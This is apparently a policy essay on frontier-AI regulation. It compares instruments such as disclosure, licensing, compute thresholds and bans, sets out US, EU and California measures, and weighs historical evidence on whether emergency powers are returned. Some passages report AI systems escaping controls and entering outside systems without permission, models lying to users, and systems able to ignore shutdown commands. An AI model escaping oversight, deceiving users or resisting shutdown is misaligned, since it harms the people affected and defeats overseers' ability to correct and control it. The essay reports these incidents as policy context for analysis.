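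Rules set in advance require the regulator to know which measure works. If it orders the wrong one, every firm will spend $10 billion on something useless. It is therefore better to combine rules with liability, which gives firms some reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. Amodei's proposal keeps both liability and rules set in advance.

### Ten instruments, from mild to severe

The table arranges the main instruments roughly by how much they restrict developers.

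| Instrument | Threat it presupposes | Who gains authority | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A danger that a company can see and outsiders can't | Officials and the public, who learn more but can't stop anything | Companies don't report what they haven't looked for |
| Liability | Harm that leaves victims who can sue and a firm that can pay | Courts | The damage exceeds the firm's wealth |
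| Audit | Companies that test badly or break their own rules | Auditors and whoever chooses them | Auditors depend on the firms they check |
| Pre-deployment approval | A model that becomes dangerous once customers have it | A licensing agency | The harm begins during training or internal use |
| Compute threshold | Danger that grows with the amount of training | Whoever sets and updates the number | Better algorithms reach the same ability below it |
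| Hardware tracking | Someone training a dangerous model in secret | Export officials, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Smuggling, or training that needs few chips |
| Shutdown powers | A running system that could do grave harm within hours or days | The official who gives the order | The order comes too late, or copies run elsewhere |
| Nationalization | Private owners who can't control or protect the technology | The executive and probably the armed forces | The state races, and no outsider can restrain it |
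| Treaty | Harm that a developer in any country could cause | Member states and their inspectors | A great power cheats or leaves |
| Ban | A system that nobody can make safe | Prosecutors and whoever interprets the definition | The definition covers too much or too little |

The ranking is only approximate. A treaty may require no more than a telephone line, and a compute threshold has no effect until a law attaches a duty to it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and attaches a fairly mild duty to it. Developers above the threshold would have to give information to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying a model. The programme would supply Congress with evidence for later decisions, and the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems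 the bill covers.

A threshold also becomes outdated. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, efficiency gains make up the difference between a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and one of 10²⁶ in about two years. After five years, a developer could use about 4 × 10²² operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁵. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering the models lawmakers were worried about, but if they keep lowering it, the rule eventually applies to universities and small firms.

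People who want severe measures often also support mild ones. MIRI, which drafted the superintelligence treaty, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary that calls the bill "an exciting step" despite a few small problems. Its author values the knowledge and the institution that the bill would create. Opponents of a ban therefore have reason to read disclosure bills carefully, since an office that collects reports could later issue licences.

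Audits also have support from a different kind of lawmaker. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft for a federal law on frontier AI. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among its defined terms. The second term concerns the judgement that Chauncey Starr thought society should make, rather than engineers. Transformer titled its newsletter issue on the proposal *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

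The same issue mentions a weak form of nationalization. Senior officials in the Trump administration had reportedly discussed buying stakes in large AI companies, and Sam Altman had raised the idea that OpenAI might give the government shares. A shareholder can influence a company without running it. But a government with shares would lose money whenever it held back a profitable model, so partial ownership could make it a less reliable regulator.

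Some proposals combine many instruments. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote a model law that included permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new federal office and instructions for emergency powers. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* examines it in detail. The combination makes some sense because each instrument makes up for a failure of another. Hardware tracking, for example, can expose a developer who never applied for a permit. But a single vote would also create several new kinds of authority, including some that supporters of the law may not want.

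### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest of these proposals to reach Congress is a bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

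The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports. A system qualifies if it does either of the following:

- It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition is broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A system slightly better than people at just over half of all tasks might count, depending largely on whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The second definition would cover a system that is poor at most things but very good at, say, designing viruses. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the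 federal government as an example of disempowerment. A regulator could not test this ability directly and would have to infer it from smaller tests.

The sponsors had started with a wider definition. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, also included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the first wording might have outlawed GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release.

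The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

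These warning signs may matter more in practice than the ban on superintelligence. The bill could cover systems that companies already sell if the documented cases of current models lying to users count as a capacity to deceive. Far fewer systems would qualify if the law required deception that was deliberate, repeated and serious, so whoever writes the test would decide much of which systems the ban covers.

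#### The pause and the new department

A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, but many existing models already exceed it. The pause would start immediately and, according to Stan, end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

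The pause's weakest point is that it would last until the department was fully staffed, which few government agencies ever are. A president would nominate the department's head, the Senate would confirm that person and Congress would provide the money, so any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who disliked the pause could also end it sooner by quickly filling the department with people who favoured loose rules. The length of the pause would not depend on whether AI had become safer in either case.

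After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command.

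The department could also act against existing systems. Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The sponsors' release adds that it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Disconnection would be a fairly modest step if it affected a single data centre during an attack, but a drastic one if half the country's hospitals used the system.

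Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorization, intellectual property and other assets. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

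Under dissolution, as under liability, the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Dissolution would still deter more than liability, because the government could impose it for breaking the rules, before any disaster happened. Prison can also deter managers who have little money to lose compared with the harm they might cause. Neither penalty would deter someone who believed that a superintelligence would soon make them impossible to punish.

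#### Its reach abroad and its chances

The bill would bind developers in the United States but not elsewhere. To address development abroad, it would make it official American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, direct the new department to work on them with the State Department, and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the United States would stop first and negotiate afterwards. This could show other countries that the United States is serious, but it would also give up something that American negotiators might have offered in exchange for a Chinese halt.

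The sponsors rely on product-safety arguments as well as forecasts of extinction. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission. Casar defended compulsory rules by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". These arguments support testing and licensing well, but justifying a permanent ban requires the further claim that no test or licence could ever be good enough.

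Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who expects an "existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". If such a group won't endorse the ban, winning over the rest of Congress will be difficult.

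The two bills are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Common Dreams reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should at least make a hearing easier to get. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has since called for the same pause, regulator and permanent ban. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him, and they have not yet shown majority support in either.

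### What governments have actually adopted

The American measures that have taken effect are much milder. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process it created for sharing frontier models with the government before public release as voluntary. Early access could help officials warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of cyberattack, but the order gives them no power to stop a release.

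The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it as a law. A company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment, although the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act, because it can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

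Trump had also announced plans for an AI Force and a federal AI chief. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, now called the Super Intelligence Force. The appointment created no new powers over companies, since a president can't give a regulator powers simply by naming an official. It matters more that he chose an intelligence chief. Securitization theory predicts that an issue will move towards security institutions once leaders see it as a threat, and an intelligence chief will probably pay more attention to China and espionage than a consumer-protection official would.

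The names are misleading, though, because they suggest that the government had accepted the warnings about superintelligence. Trump rejected those warnings in his United Nations speech, where he also said that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. The accord and the force therefore concern AI in general.

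American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025 after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the law depends much more on publicity and whistleblowers than on fines.

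#### The same threshold in Brussels

The European Union has the strongest powers of this group. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. Under the Act, however, companies can keep training while they meet their obligations. A European provider or an American company selling in Europe must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can also try to show that its model does not carry systemic risk.

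Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict sales of a model or require the company to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is a substantial sum but small compared with what it could lose by falling behind its competitors.

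Withdrawal gives the Commission real power to stop a model, but only in the European market. The Commission can't prevent a company from training a model in California. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it probably wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. The American executive order has the same gap, because it concerns sharing models before public release. California's law comes closer to covering such models because it also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but it gives the state no power to halt that use.

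Talks between states have produced even less. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the same week that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. The American government instead announced the hotline for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Neither lets one country inspect the other. Both may still be worth having, because governments are unlikely to agree on how to count each other's chips if they can't agree on how to report an accident.

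### Adopted and proposed measures

The following count covers the main measures described so far. It includes only those aimed at frontier AI or the hardware behind it.

| | Adopted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Binding on companies | EU rules for general-purpose models; California's SB 53 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; data-centre moratorium; AI OVERWATCH Act; Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill; Obernolte's draft; Amodei's law; the 2024 model law |
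| Voluntary, or internal to government | Executive Order 14409; White House Accord; Super Intelligence Force | None |
| Between states, or with no form settled | US–China incident channel and dialogue | MIRI's draft treaty; OpenAI's limits on superintelligence |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

The data-centre moratorium comes from another Sanders bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (March 2026). The bill would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

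Six of the nine proposals would forbid some development or construction in advance: Sanders's two bills, Amodei's law, the 2024 model law, OpenAI's limits and the draft treaty. Of the six adopted measures, only the European rules include a power to take a model off the market. The other five rely on disclosure, voluntary checks, promises or discussion.

A count like this exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because few bills get through Congress and proposals are easy to write. It also leaves out most AI lawmaking, which has little to do with survival. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's table of bills, includes one bill that would help copyright owners find out whether companies had trained models on their work and another on fraudulent advertising. In August neither had moved past introduction. Congress is slow to pass modest AI bills too, so its failure to pass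 the ban doesn't simply reflect its view of the danger.

Framing AI as a threat to human survival has so far led mostly to disclosure, audits and promises. No government in this group has used that threat to impose binding rules on AI companies without its lawmakers' approval, a result that critics of emergency power might not expect. The two measures that compel companies passed through elected legislatures in the ordinary way. Trump created the executive order, the accord and the force without a vote of Congress, but none of them compels a company to do anything.

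The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk is the closest thing to an exceptional measure against an AI company. It suggests that governments can gain coercive power faster by citing national security than by citing a threat to humanity, at least in the United States, where courts and officials already have rules for national security.

The critics worry mainly about what governments would do after a disaster or under a president who believed the warnings, so this record doesn't refute them. ExecutiveGov reports that in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because autonomous agents had escaped from controlled environments. A worse incident could lead Congress to pass such bills quickly, and the ones that would grant the strongest powers are already written.

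Some of the firmest limits on AI hardware have come from voters with ordinary complaints, mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. According to a count cited by Landes, about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in the November elections, and about 33 restrictive ones passed.

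## Whether exceptional powers are given back: the historical evidence

No government has held strong powers over AI for long enough to show whether it would give them up, so predictions are based on earlier emergencies. Critics of emergency power expect authorities to keep the powers they are given, while people who want a treaty or a licensing agency tend to assume that either can end when the danger does.

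### Democracies under emergency rule

A state of emergency usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and suspends some civil rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, count at least 137 countries that had one or more between 1985 and 2014.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The two political scientists had described an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). For that version, they used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, and identified 54 cases in which democracy declined substantially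 or collapsed. They then compared democracies with and without an emergency, controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality, and put the increase at 59 percent. The exact figure therefore depends a good deal on the data and the model.

A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk small. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 7 percent. However, Good Authority reports that democracy collapsed in 86 percent of the cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency.

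The harder problem is that a crisis can cause both a state of emergency and a decline in democracy. Suppose that democracy declines in 10 percent of crisis years and 2 percent of calm years, whether or not the government declares an emergency. If five eighths of emergency years are crisis years, but only a quarter of other years are, democracy declines in 7 percent of emergency years and 4 percent of other years. A researcher would see the same 75 percent increase even though the emergency powers had done no harm. Adjusting for wealth and inequality removes only part of this problem, because a rich and fairly equal country can also have a coup attempt.

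Turkey declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. The plotters were themselves a danger to democracy, but President Erdoğan used the emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency ended in 2018, but Erdoğan kept much of the power it had given him. By then, Turkey had adopted a new constitution that let the president govern by decree, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* (2026) describes.

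The institute compares Turkey with four other countries where democracy had already declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline, but it does show how much their outcomes can differ. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary moved from an emergency over migration to one over Covid-19 and then one over the war in Ukraine, often using powers unrelated to the crisis. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building. Crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the soldiers stopped him within a night, and he lost his office.

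Whether an emergency harms democracy seems to depend on its cause. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those over domestic man-made events were. One explanation is that a natural disaster doesn't give leaders a reason to arrest opponents. Another is that political turmoil damages democracy with or without emergency powers. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

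Governments also break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. They found that autocracies were more likely to break the rules than democracies, and that unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to give its approval, perhaps partly because each additional requirement is another one a government can violate.

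Bjørnskov and Voigt have also used natural disasters to separate cause from effect, since governments don't cause events such as earthquakes. They compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, such as suspending rights or censoring the press, and the two economists infer that governments misuse these powers. But the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, and powers that were not used can hardly explain the deaths. Countries with such constitutions may instead be worse at rescue work.

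An AI emergency could resemble either kind. If a swarm of AI agents disabled hospital computers unprompted, the government would face something like an epidemic. If officials blamed China, a company or a protest movement, they would have an enemy, and the findings on political turmoil would be the better guide. Critics of emergency power most fear an emergency declared over a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which neither kind closely matches.

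### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grows like a ratchet. It expands during a war or a depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. Higgs was concerned more with the range of decisions officials may make than with spending. Laws and agencies from one crisis remain available in the next, and people get used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt cited it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the United States.

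In 1973, a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency since 1933. Four declarations were still in force, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's, and about 470 legal provisions gave the president special powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on the old declarations and made new declarations lapse after a year unless the president renewed them.

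A US president can renew a national emergency with just a signature. Jimmy Carter declared one over the hostages in Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025, more than four decades after the hostages came home. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted against his emergency over the border wall. A commentary from Temple University calls this an "exit problem". The people who write emergency laws carefully specify who may declare an emergency and how, but give much less thought to how it should end.

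In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) writes that declaring a national emergency now gives the US president access to 137 statutory powers. One lets the president shut down or take over communications facilities, and a president alarmed about AI might try to use it against data centres without any new law. Goitein, of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, writes that presidents rarely abused these powers before 2019. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, almost all of them, in her view, to get around Congress. If she is right, Congress left dangerous powers in the law for four decades and relied on presidents to restrain themselves.

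Spending fits the ratchet less well. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 percent at the height of the Second World War, then fell below 12 percent by 1948. The government ended rationing and most price controls within two years of victory, but kept the wartime practice of withholding income tax from wages.

Higgs's claim also depends on comparing America with an America that had no crises, which nobody can do. War cannot be the only cause of government growth, because Sweden stayed out of both world wars and its government still eventually grew larger than the American one relative to the economy. The ratchet is also not automatic, since Higgs's history includes the depression of the 1890s, when the federal government mostly refused to expand. He attributes this refusal to the beliefs of the time.

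*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on how attacks affect democracies, considers emergency powers as one of three possible routes to decline. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does more harm by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics than by prompting emergency powers. By that reasoning, people worried about overreach should pay at least as much attention to a permanent AI agency as to a dramatic thirty-day order.

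### Atomic energy after 1945

The atom bomb is the closest precedent for treating one technology as a danger to everybody. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan would have created an international authority to own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would also license and inspect less dangerous work. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

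The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, which only the Americans had, and arrange controls afterwards. Each side asked the other to accept the risk in the meantime. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb project, disliked foreign inspections, and expected to be outvoted in any body without a veto. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

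Baruch's insistence on removing the veto probably made agreement harder, though Stalin was unlikely to accept inspectors on any terms. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence keeps a veto for the United States and China, which should make it easier for them to join.

While the United Nations was debating, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and almost all the plants that made it. Private firms could not own reactors or patent atomic weapons. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The commission could not share industrial knowledge with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.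 That restriction had a condition for ending, but it depended on the kind of agreement that Baruch and Gromyko were failing to reach.

The government's monopoly on nuclear energy loosened fairly soon. In 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own nuclear fuel. Electricity companies and manufacturers had wanted a share of the industry, but few people pressed as hard against the secrecy, because outsiders could not tell what they were missing. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used no classified documents. The government dropped the case only after similar material appeared elsewhere. The legal category for nuclear secrets still exists, and the information in it has no automatic release date.

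AI resembles atomic energy in that a few states lead and each fears that the others will cheat. But the American government already owned the bomb factories in 1946, whereas private companies now build the leading AI models and sell them to the public. A state monopoly on AI would have to take something from powerful firms, which would make it harder to create and give those firms a strong reason to want back what they lost. Atomic secrecy is a closer parallel to the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If the law forbade people to publish certain algorithms, few outsiders could judge whether the ban was still necessary.

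### The ozone layer

Governments have also dealt with a worldwide danger without concentrating much power. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

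National governments enforce the treaty. They control their own manufacturers, report production figures and restrict trade in these chemicals with any country outside the treaty. Poorer countries received extra time, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps the poorer ones change their factories. The members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that binds those who voted against. This transfers real authority, but only over a list of chemicals.

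Checking compliance with the treaty also does not require watching individuals, because instruments can detect CFCs in the air far from their source. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

The politics were unusually favourable. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing replacements. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, because preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the cuts would cost. In the AI race game, by contrast, each state does better by building whether or not its rival does. A little cheating on CFCs was also tolerable. A factory that broke the rules for a year would thin the ozone layer only slightly, whereas people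 who fear extinction from AI think one secret superintelligence could cause it.

AI does have few leading producers, at least while training needs scarce chips. But nobody has found a safe substitute that promises the same profits or military advantage, and air sampling cannot detect a training run. The Montreal Protocol shows that a worldwide danger does not always produce emergency rule, but it is much weaker evidence that a treaty on superintelligence could work with equally light enforcement.

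### A surveillance power with an end date

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is a useful test of sunset clauses because Congress wrote one into it from the start. It let the FBI seek orders from a secret court to obtain "any tangible things", such as business records, for terrorism or espionage investigations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress passes section 215, to expire at the end of 2005 |
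| March 2006 | After two short extensions, Congress renews it until the end of 2009 and makes 14 of the Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent |
| May 2006 | The secret court approves using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Congress extends it four times, finally to June 2015 |
| June 2013 | Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, reveals the phone programme |
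| June 2015 | Section 215 lapses briefly, then Congress renews it until December 2019 but ends bulk collection |
| March 2020 | It lapses after one more short extension |

The records in the phone programme showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. For its first seven years, most Americans did not know the programme existed. Members of Congress could learn about it in classified briefings but could not explain it to voters, so they repeatedly renewed a power whose main use the public could not discuss.

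The sunset clause worked much better once people knew what they were debating. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the programme. The approaching expiry date then forced Congress to decide. But people knew about the programme because of Snowden's leak, which was a crime under American law, and oversight should not have to depend on illegal leaks.

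The final lapse was partly an accident. In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and the effort collapsed after President Trump threatened a veto. Congress never decided that the danger was over. Investigators may still use section 215 in cases that began before it lapsed, and the government kept other surveillance powers, including one over foreigners' communications that Congress renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Congress created the section 215 power for four years and it lasted eighteen, but it did end while terrorism continued.

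An expiry date limits emergency powers less when the legislature does whatever the president wants. El Salvador's state of emergency began in March 2022 as a measure against gangs, and Lawfare discusses it as part of a wider trend. Each decree lasts only 30 days, but legislators renewed the emergency every month through the end of 2025.

Chip tracking and confidential reports on training runs would resemble section 215 quite closely. Officials could not publish everything they learned without helping China or exposing trade secrets, so voters would again have to judge a power by how officials described it.

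### When great powers do not act

States can fail by doing too little as well as by keeping too much power. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why they so seldom take extraordinary action to protect humanity. His dissertation covered international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. According to the summary in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, he found that success or failure depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or saw each other as rivals.

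Sears used three variables to explain whether attempts to protect humanity succeeded or failed: how stable the balance of power was, how strong the groups pressing each government were and what they wanted, and what leaders believed about the threat. The attempts failed when these conditions encouraged leaders to fear another country more than the common danger. On this account, Baruch's plan failed because it needed the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other when they were becoming enemies.

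Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023) reports that Sears classified a wider set of issues by whether the great powers had agreed that they faced a threat to survival and needed to take extraordinary action. He found that they had agreed on three (nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter) but not on the other five (atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI and biodiversity loss). This suggests that inaction may be a more common failure than overreach.

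The count depends heavily on what qualifies as success. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count, since the Soviet Union cheated, and suggests that the control of anti-missile defences was a better example of agreement. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are stricter, holding in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that every attempt to have the world treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to humanity has failed so far. A tally of eight issues also cannot show how much harm a stronger response would have done, because nobody tried a stronger response to most of them.

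Inaction and overreach can also happen together. After the Baruch Plan failed, states never put the bomb under international control to protect humanity, but the United States kept its nuclear secrecy, gave one person the power to order a launch and had built more than 31,000 warheads by 1967. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the strategic thinking of rival great powers justified deterrence and obscured the alternative of protecting humanity as a whole. Hobson and Corry doubt that a government can easily separate security from the state, and warn against applying national security practices to the whole planet. The same could happen with AI if the great powers failed to agree on restraint and each built a secret programme under emergency powers.

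### Why some powers last

The American cases differ in ways that help to explain how long each power lasted.

| Power | Could the public see its effects? | What if lawmakers did nothing? | Who wanted it gone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime price controls | Yes, in every shop | It expired | Many businesses | Mostly gone within two years of victory |
| Atomic monopoly | Partly | It continued | Companies that wanted to enter the industry | Loosened after eight years |
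| Atomic secrecy | Rarely | It continued | Some scientists and journalists | Still in force |
| National emergencies since 1976 | Usually | The president could renew it | Varies | Some have lasted for decades |
| Section 215 | Not the phone programme, until 2013 | It expired | Civil liberties groups and some members of both parties | Lapsed after eighteen years |

Whether a power lapses or continues by default matters a great deal. Supporters of section 215 needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to keep it, whereas opponents of a national emergency that the president wants to keep need two thirds of both chambers to end it. An equally unpopular power can therefore lapse under the first rule and survive under the second. But an expiry date did little to limit bulk collection until the public learned about the collection, and nuclear companies got the change they wanted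 without an expiry date, so defaults explain only part of the difference between the cases. These are also five well-known cases from one country, too few to show how much each condition matters.

Whether a restriction is overreach depends on whether anyone could tell that the danger had passed and then lift the restriction. Duration alone is a poor measure. The Montreal Protocol is nearly forty years old, and ending it would be a mistake as long as companies could go back to making CFCs. A limit on superintelligence might also need to last for decades if the danger lasted that long.

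The AI proposals differ considerably in how likely they are to outlast their purpose. A waiting period between models would cost large companies money every time it applied, and they would complain to Congress. If anything, such a rule might end too soon. Sanders's pause would continue by default until a new department was ready, but the companies it stopped would fight it from the start. A ban on publishing certain research is more likely to outlast its purpose, because it would restrict a small number of specialists and could hide the evidence needed to argue against it.

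## Weighing catastrophe against entrenched rule, and limiting strong powers

A restriction that outlasts its purpose does limited damage if voters can eventually remove the people who enforce it. The worst case is a ruler nobody can ever remove, and many people who fear extinction from AI consider that a comparable catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that anyone who worries about AI taking power from people should also worry about AI helping a few people take power from everyone else.

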